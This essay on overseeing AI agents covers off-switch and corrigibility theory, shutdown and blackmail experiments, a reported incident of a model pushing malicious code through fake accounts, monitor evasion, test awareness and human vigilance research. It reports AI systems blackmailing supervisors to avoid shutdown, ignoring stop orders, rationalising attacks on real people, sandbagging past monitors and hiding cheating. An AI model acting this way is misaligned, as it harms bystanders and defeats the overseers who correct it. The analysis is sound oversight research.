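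Organisations can also give the watcher more time. They can hold large payments for a day, limit how fast an agent acts or keep backups that it can't reach. Requiring approval gives the most time, because the action waits until the person decides. But even at ten seconds each, 10,000 actions a day would take nearly 28 hours to approve. People can therefore review only some of the actions, and the safeguard depends on whoever or whatever selects them.

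### The off-switch game

The arithmetic so far assumes that the AI leaves the watcher alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI that could bypass the watcher would have a reason not to. Omohundro's argument about the chess-playing robot suggests that it usually would have no such reason.

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan without waiting for the person's approval, for instance by first disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, or it can propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure how good the plan is for them.

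Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for a person who always chooses correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Waiting is best because the person knows something that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a person who always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

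Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*. Waiting is the robot's best option as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%, which allows for a very poor watcher. Above that point, its best option is to switch itself off, so nothing terrible happens in this example.

The result is less comforting when the robot expects the plan to be good on average, because its alternative to asking is then to go ahead. With the same two payoffs, the robot tolerates fewer human errors as its confidence grows:

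| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking | Asking pays if the person's error rate is below | Otherwise the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% | switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% | acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% | acts without asking |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a milder form of human error, in which the person errs mostly when little is at stake, but they found the same tension. The robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices track the plan's real value. It shrinks as the plan's average value moves away from zero and as the person becomes more likely to overrule the robot's own best guess. Sometimes we would want the robot to ignore the person. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone,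 where the child should not be able to switch the car off.

Designers need to make the robot uncertain, but not too uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too certain, and knows that the person is irrational, has less reason to accept being switched off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is not much use.

### When the AI is overconfident or mistaken

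In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows that a small rate of error in a human's answers can remove an AI's reason to ask. In one example, an AI assistant is 90% sure that its user would like an expensive hotel, and estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if her answers are perfectly reliable. That advantage disappears if her answers mislead the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time, which could happen because a message is garbled or because she is wrong about her own preferences.

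Neth accepts that a confident assistant can reasonably discount an answer that is probably a mistake, if the assistant started with sensible beliefs. But the off-switch game was attractive because the AI would defer even if designers hadn't described human wishes correctly in advance. If deference depends on the AI's starting beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

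*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that is mistaken about what people want. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the AI counts the −50 as +54. The faulty AI then takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. In 5% of all cases this loses 50, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person could gain even if everything else went perfectly.

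Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because the faulty AI has no incentive to. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the person can benefit again, by 0.9 on average, but only if the AI can't avoid the point at which the person would use the switch. Carey argues that the switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right, because people need it most when the rest has gone wrong. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that overrides everything else. The AI must also have no incentive to damage the module.

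Some of the game's inventors had already studied mistaken models in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). They found that a robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant extras. They advised designers to err on the side of obedience. They also suggested that the robot could follow orders at first and check whether its model would have predicted them. Carey objects that a robot that confused two actions could pass this check. If one of those actions was shutting down, the robot might then ignore shutdown orders permanently.

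*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* offers a more general defence, but also finds new cases in which the result fails. If the game lasts 100 rounds, a robot that hears "shut down" after proposing a bad plan does better to sit idle for a round and then propose something else, because shutting down would lose it the other 99. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this. The post's defence is that strict obedience may be the wrong standard. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless, and the robots that fail the strict test mostly pause or seek more information rather than carry out the plan the person has just rejected. This is a good argument for a robot that is as unsure as it should be, but it doesn't answer Carey's case of a faulty AI that is confidently wrong.

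An AI can have a reason to bypass the watcher even if its goals are perfect and the watcher never makes a mistake in reasoning. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, but the assistant knows only which system its code is for. Code for the old system is worth +3 on that system and −1 on the new one. Code for the new system is worth +5 on that system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person does best to agree only if the system is new, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, the average is 1.75.

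The assistant in this example is helping, but the person can't tell. If the assistant could tell the person everything it knew, it could always defer without making the outcome worse. Sharing only part of what it knows is less reliable, and Garber and colleagues found cases in which this led the AI to defer less. That matters for supervision because a person watching a capable agent will often know less about the task than the agent does.

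Rivalry can also give AI systems a reason not to wait for human approval. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, considers two systems that would each wait if they were alone. If each expects that the other might act first, both may go ahead without asking.

### Corrigibility, or more than tolerating the switch

Corrigibility is a stricter requirement than obeying a switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term in *Corrigibility* (2015) to describe an AI that cooperates with correction. A corrigible AI tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and it doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure that any new systems it builds are correctable too.

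They then tried to design a much simpler AI, one that merely handled a shutdown button properly, and could not find a satisfactory way to do it. The natural idea is to give the AI one reward for its task and another for shutting down if someone presses the button. As an illustration, say the task is worth 10 and there is an even chance that the watcher will press the button. For 1 point of task value, the AI can falsely reassure the watcher, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or it can alarm the watcher, which raises the chance to 90%. Its average reward is then:

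| Reward for shutting down | Leave the watcher alone | Falsely reassure the watcher | Alarm the watcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

In every row the AI shuts down when somebody presses the button, so it would pass a test of the button. But if the shutdown reward is too low, the AI does best by deceiving the watcher into not pressing, and if the reward is too high, it does best by frightening the watcher into pressing. It has no reason to interfere only in the middle row. Soares and colleagues proved the general version of this, and pointed out that an AI whose shutdown reward is too high might do real harm to get people to press the button.

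It seems natural, then, to keep the AI in the middle row by always giving it, on shutdown, exactly the utility it expected from continuing. This is called utility indifference. One defect is that the AI won't make any effort to keep the switch working. For example, if it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even slight inconvenience to make the machines respond to a stop command.

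Compensating an AI for shutdown has a stranger defect, which is that it can give the AI a reason to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose the AI earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just waiting for the result is worth 5 on average. Now suppose it can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so continuing is worth 10, and the compensation for shutdown, which is set to match, rises to 10 as well. The AI builds the arm because it then gets 10 either way. An AI that couldn't reach its button might do something destructive after every piece of bad luck so that people would press it. A watcher who saw this AI shut down promptly every time would not know that it was arranging the shutdowns.

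Researchers have since proposed several solutions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an AI's goal to meet most of the original requirements for handling a shutdown button, and extends the method to systems that the AI builds. Nayebi (2026) offers a formal solution to the off-switch game that ranks separate goals instead of adding them together. Other researchers would make shutdown the AI's main goal. Goldstein and Robinson (*Shutdown-seeking AI*, 2024) present this as a tripwire, since an AI that worked out how to escape human control would use its freedom to turn itself off. Conitzer (*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, 2026) compares it to a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, but warns that such an AI might first create other powerful systems to make sure it stayed off.

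In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that theorems about shutdown show the problem to be as hard as people think. One theorem, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, states that under certain assumptions, an AI that expects to do better with its shutdown button unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad objects that this leaves out what happens when somebody asks the AI to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an AI that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that would rather keep what it has found in its mouth but drops it when told to.

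The objection limits what the theorem proves about AI in general. To predict a catastrophe, one would also need to argue that the AI will be badly confused about what people want or largely indifferent to it. But those are the cases a watcher is meant to handle. Carey's faulty AI received its instructions correctly and still got the value of the risky action backwards.

Thorstad also considers the drawbacks of the remedies. One method trains agents to be neutral about how long they keep running, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. This worked well in small computer games, but such an agent extends the game only about half the time, even if a longer game would let it collect far more coins. An organisation might accept that drawback in an agent that could do great damage, but not in one that sorts invoices.

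### The missing numbers

These games may not describe present AI systems. Neth notes that nothing in a language model's design clearly corresponds to the rule of choosing whatever has the highest expected value. Training might produce deference without any such calculation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable. The paper leaves open whether a habit learned that way would carry over to situations unlike those in training.

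Where the theory does apply, its conclusion depends on numbers that can't be derived from the theory itself. A 5% error rate in the watcher would be harmless with a robot that is 60% sure of its plan, but a robot that is 99% sure would go ahead without asking. Experimenters can measure how often people notice rare signals and how long they take to respond. They can also estimate how often two watchers miss the same thing by giving both the same planted problems. But to be 95% confident that a watcher misses fewer than one dangerous action in a thousand, an organisation would have to plant about 3,000 of them and see the watcher catch every one.

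The rate of dangerous actions is harder to estimate. If an agent has completed a million actions without a dangerous one, the true rate could be as high as three in a million, by the same 95% standard. At 10,000 actions a day, that would be about 11 dangerous actions a year. This bound holds only if the agent keeps behaving as it has so far, and an agent waiting for a chance to turn against its controllers would change its behavior when the chance came.

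## Experiments on how AI models behave when they are watched or about to be shut down

Researchers have tried to estimate some of the values that the off-switch game leaves unspecified. They place language models in staged situations where a model could gain something by working against a person, and count how often it does. Companies and governments have run many such tests since 2025. The results depend heavily on wording, and the models increasingly recognise that they are being tested.

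### The watcher as a target

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. In its best-known scenario, a model handles email for a fictional company. It learns from the emails that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. Thorstad recounts that Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

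Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies and found that Claude was not unusual in resorting to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the rates do not describe current ones.

The researchers also varied the motive. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others the company's plans conflicted with the goal it had given the model. Either could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. In a related scenario, models had the chance to leak company secrets, but none did so in a control version with no threat of replacement and no goal conflict. Instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

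In a more extreme scenario, the supervisor was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs.

These experiments don't show how often an AI would blackmail a real supervisor. Lynch and colleagues knew of no such case in real use. They deliberately left the models few other ways to pursue their goals, and placed the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of emails. A real assistant would come across any affair among thousands of routine messages, and could usually object to a decision by ordinary means.

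But the experiment does show that a model can target a person because that person can switch it off. A blackmailed watcher may notice and understand the problem and have a working switch, yet not use it, and nobody else would know why. An organisation could reduce this risk by denying an agent access to its watcher's private correspondence, or by letting several people order a shutdown independently.

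### Carrying on after an order to stop

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested shutdown more directly. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models request and answer maths problems one at a time. Partway through, the models learned that their next request would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer more problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

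One objection is that the models had conflicting instructions. They had been told to finish the problems, and nothing suggested that the shutdown had any purpose beyond interrupting them. A model that carried on might simply have guessed that the task mattered more.

Schlatter and colleagues tested this by telling the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, which supports the objection for those two models, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

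Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then made the instructions even clearer. They told three leading models how to shut themselves down, which was to request the next problem as before, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down because it would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. An AI trying to preserve itself should have resisted more when told this.

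In Palisade's experiments, models were more likely to resist shutdown when told that they would never run again. They were also less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where an operator normally puts standing rules, than in the user's message. An organisation that relied on a standing rule might therefore have a weaker safeguard than it assumed.

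Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that we can learn much about a catastrophe from this. He argues that continuing to solve maths problems harms nobody, that the evidence comes from a single task, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance. The results for the other 12 models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

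These are good reasons not to infer a drive for survival, but they are less reassuring about whether a stop command will work. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails may not have been trying to resist her, but it still kept going. Clearer instructions would help if ambiguity is the cause, but someone who has just noticed an agent doing damage may not have time to explain which instruction takes priority. A switch outside the model doesn't depend on how the model interprets a message.

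### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, introduces the institute's attempt to find out why the model did this.

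If Mythos 5 attacked because it wrongly believed that no real people were involved, correcting that belief should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and that the model was on the real internet.

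Starting from each edited summary, the researchers let the model continue for up to 50 turns in some runs, while a simulator with no internet access supplied realistic responses to its actions. In other runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. This let them compare what the model did with what it said about the same situation.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits, but it still attacked with all 16 edits in place, in every run the researchers observed.

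An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary of earlier work, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers note that such an order would normally come from the operator or user, and the model might give it more weight coming from them. Even so, a watcher would expect a prohibition like this to work every time.

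Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Six of the seven in this comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The gap matters because asking an agent about its plans is one of a watcher's easiest checks. Someone who paused Mythos 5 and asked whether its next step would hurt anyone could have received a correct answer, let it continue, and seen it take the step anyway. Answers about past conduct may also be unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes UK AISI tests in which all five models cheated on security tasks and most would not admit it when asked.

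The July case is also relevant to supervision because a maintainer decides whether to accept other people's changes to a project. The maintainer was therefore a human in the loop, although one who had never agreed to supervise an AI. Like the supervisor in the blackmail scenario, the maintainer came under pressure because the decision was theirs.

### Reasons that make an attack look acceptable

Järviniemi and colleagues examined runs in which AI models attacked, and found explicit reasoning about the harm they could do in only 11% to 57% of them, depending on the model. In the other runs, a person reading the model's written reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought, would not have seen that warning sign.

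When the models did consider harm, they often dismissed the concern. Mythos 5, for example, often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification like this one, and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested.

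These invalid justifications all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. If the model had only been confused, we would expect some mistakes in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues see the pattern as support for what they call motivated reasoning, in which the model wrongly concludes that its way of completing the task is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly.

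A model's claim that its targets are simulated makes supervision harder, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. The claim gives a reviewer an innocent explanation for what follows, and in a security test it is usually true. Automated reviewers face the same difficulty. Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident of its own, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, found that the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour there, because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified it. If human and automated reviewers both rely on the model's explanation, they can fail together. Checking the claim against an independent source, such as a list of the systems that belong to the test, would avoid this.

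### What models released in late 2026 do

Newer Anthropic models did better in the replay, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all. But it reasoned more often that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that reasoned this way generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

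The evidence on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears contradictory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. Later that month, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

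Both findings can be true. Most programming tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, but UK AISI's scenarios asked it to complete a security challenge, and breaking into something outside the challenge could look like progress. UK AISI had also turned off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. OpenAI's result is more relevant to a company using Astra to write software, and UK AISI's to one using it to test its own defences.

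OpenAI's lower number of flags may also be due to the model revealing less to its monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks too. These tests don't show that Astra hides such behaviour without being told to, but they leave open the possibility that monitors raised fewer flags because they missed more, not because the model behaved better.

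Tests for deliberate sabotage have been more encouraging. In November 2025, UK AISI found no instances of three Anthropic models sabotaging safety research. In its April 2026 tests, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously attempt it either. However, when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it at roughly twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6.

UK AISI also warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that would attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success. Testers can partly address this form of the treacherous turn problem by creating scenarios in which success looks certain, but the easier they make sabotage, the more the opportunity looks like a trap.

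### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the test results are misleading. The blackmail study suggests how large this effect could be. In one version, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test.

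Suppose these two rates stayed fixed while the model became better at spotting tests. If it recognised 20% of them, it would blackmail in about 45% of all runs. If it recognised 90%, the overall rate would fall to about 11%. A safety report would then show a large improvement, even though the model blackmailed just as often as before when it thought a situation was real.

This comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the restraint, because the researchers did not assign the belief at random. A model already inclined to blackmail might have been more likely to describe the situation as real. The replay study tested causes more directly by changing the information the model received, and it found that the model's behaviour did not follow its stated beliefs at all.

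Suspicion of a test can also make behaviour worse. Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets by claiming they were simulated. The effect seems to depend on what kind of test the model thinks it is in. A model has a reason to hold back if it suspects someone is checking its alignment, but it may see no reason to if it thinks it is in a harmless security exercise. Testers who know only that a model suspected the situation was artificial can't tell whether it behaved better or worse than it would in real use.

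Testers cannot simply discard runs in which a model writes that it is in a simulation, because some models write this even during real use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour in these runs as important evidence. However, they left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the comparison. The method therefore works least well on some of the most capable models, and the institute is trying to make its simulations more realistic.

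Awareness that a model does not write down is harder still to measure. OpenAI tracks "verbalised metagaming", in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It calls the behaviour "oversight gaming" when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Both measures depend on the written reasoning, and Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor. A fall in either number could mean that a model thinks less about its watchers, or only that it writes less about them. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

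### From possible to frequent

An experiment that produces a harmful act shows that the act is possible. An organisation deciding how many watchers it needs also has to know how often such acts happen in its own kind of work. Published figures for models from a single company differ enormously.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that its automated tests had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in UK AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual security safeguards were off.

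By contrast, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found few serious incidents in its own records. The company first examined about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000. It later found a fourth case among transcripts that this search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

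The wider search found only four cases in 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to behave this way. The 21% comes from a few dozen runs in which a capable model had internet access, a hard security task and few restrictions. The 21% should worry a company that gives an agent similar freedom, but there is no reason to expect a rate like it from an agent that sorts invoices. Neither figure measures ordinary use by customers, since the wider search covered mainly testing and training.

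The low figure also depends on how well the search worked. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known cases again, which is some evidence that it works, but we can't tell from those cases how many others it missed. If the reviewing model tends to accept the same excuses as the models it reviews, it would overlook the cases in which the agent's reasoning made an attack look harmless. Anthropic could estimate how often this happens by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared and check each explanation against independent records of what the agent had accessed.

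## Experiments on how well people watch automated systems

Someone who reads a sample of an agent's transcripts, or watches it work, is looking for something rare among a lot of ordinary activity. Psychologists have studied tasks like this since the Second World War. They typically hide a known number of signals or faults in a task and count how many of them people find. An organisation can't measure how well its staff detect real misbehaviour this way, because it doesn't know how much there was.

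### Attention over a long watch

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). The operators were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more the longer they watched. Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory with the Clock Test. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council.

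Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and many later studies have confirmed it. The fall is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. On very demanding tasks, it can appear within the first few minutes.

The loss is only partial, however. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, people detected about 85% of signals at the start and 75% at the end. In the other two, they started near 70% and finished a little above 50%. Fresh observers therefore missed between 15% and a third of the signals, and the long watch added another 10 to 20 percentage points. These signals came about 30 times an hour, whereas the agent in the earlier calculation took one dangerous action every ten days.

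Researchers still disagree about why people get worse at watching over time. A tired observer might become less able to tell a signal from the background, or might see it as well as before but want more certainty before reporting it. In 1963 two teams published evidence, one for each explanation. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while because their minds wander. The answer affects what an organisation should do, because reducing the penalty for false alarms could help a watcher who has grown reluctant to report, but not one whose mind has wandered.

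### Why people miss rare things

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, regardless of how long they have been watching. This is called the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Targets had become 50 times rarer, but the number missed fell only about twelvefold. Similarly, when an AI agent misbehaves less often, its watcher has less to catch but may miss a larger share of it.

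Rarer targets may be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty kinds appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted only 27% of those.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30% of the cancers in a set of mammograms read during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when they read the same mammograms in a setting where cancer was common. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* cautions that the researchers chose these cases specially, so the 30% doesn't measure how good the hospital was. But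 the difference between the two settings is what matters here, and both used the same cases.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) explains that some misses happen because people get into a rhythm of answering "nothing there" and respond before they have finished looking. A watcher who approves nearly every request an agent makes could easily fall into the same rhythm. A short delay in which the watcher could take back an approval might allow some of these errors to be corrected, but it wouldn't help when the watcher looked properly and saw nothing.

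### When the machine is usually right

Mackworth's participants watched for signals without automated help, whereas a person supervising an AI agent usually also has automated monitors and relies on them to raise the alarm.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people catch more of an automated system's failures when its reliability varies than when it stays constant. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group caught about a third of the system's failures, compared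 with about four-fifths in the group whose system kept changing.

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less because it has usually worked. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. That is a good reason to give a watcher no other duties, but doing so doesn't fully solve the problem, since Mackworth's participants had no other duties either and still missed signals.

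*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes a similar experiment in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events on a simulated flight display. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid did not announce six events and gave wrong advice on six other occasions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

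Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who watched the gauges without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six. Only one of them never followed it, and 23% followed it every time. These errors are the two forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even against other evidence. Missing something because the system didn't report it is an omission error, and doing something wrong because the system recommended it is a commission error.

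The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. The more often students thought it gave bad advice, the fewer errors they made, so suspicion seems to have helped a little, but evidently not enough.

Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Judged by total accuracy alone, the aid was worth having. But if an AI is working against its controllers, the few events that the automated monitors miss matter most, and people who relied on the aid were more than ten times as likely to miss those events.

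Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. They traced complacency largely to competition for attention. Someone with several tasks will attend less to those that seem to be running smoothly, which is sensible most of the time.

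### Adding a second watcher

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested the obvious remedy, adding a second person, on a version of the same flight task. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. In each pair, a "pilot" handled the controls while a "co-pilot" helped monitor the display and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other work.

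The pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong advice. Across the whole experiment, the average was 1.85 missed events out of six and 3.25 wrong recommendations followed out of six.

We can use these figures to roughly check the theory of independent safeguards. If one person misses 31% of the unannounced events, two people whose failures were independent would both miss only about 10%, or about 0.6 of the six events. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large, though it could have missed a small one. The two people's failures must have been strongly correlated, or the second person must have made the first less careful.

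Some evidence supports the second explanation. People tend to make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, a blog post by the practitioner behavioralengineer, summarises a 2018 study by Cymek in which pairs who received no individual feedback detected fewer automation failures than people working alone.

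Visual search studies have had mixed results on whether a second person reduces the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect. In one, two people searched together, which didn't help. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that another team found that a second reader did reduce it.

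The value of a second watcher may depend largely on whether they make a separate judgement. In Skitka's experiment, the co-pilots had sums to do, and only the pilot could press the buttons. In breast screening, the second reader examines the images and reaches their own conclusion. An organisation that wants two watchers to be more effective than one should therefore have them work separately, tell each watcher how many problems they missed, and let either of them stop the agent. This would reduce loafing, but not the problems missed because both watchers rely on the same log.

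### Taking over from a machine

A watcher who notices a problem still has to deal with it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an essay on factories and aircraft rather than an experiment, explains why automation makes this harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. People therefore get the rarest and most difficult cases, while the machine does the routine work that would have kept them in practice. A formerly skilled operator who has to take over "may now be an inexperienced one".

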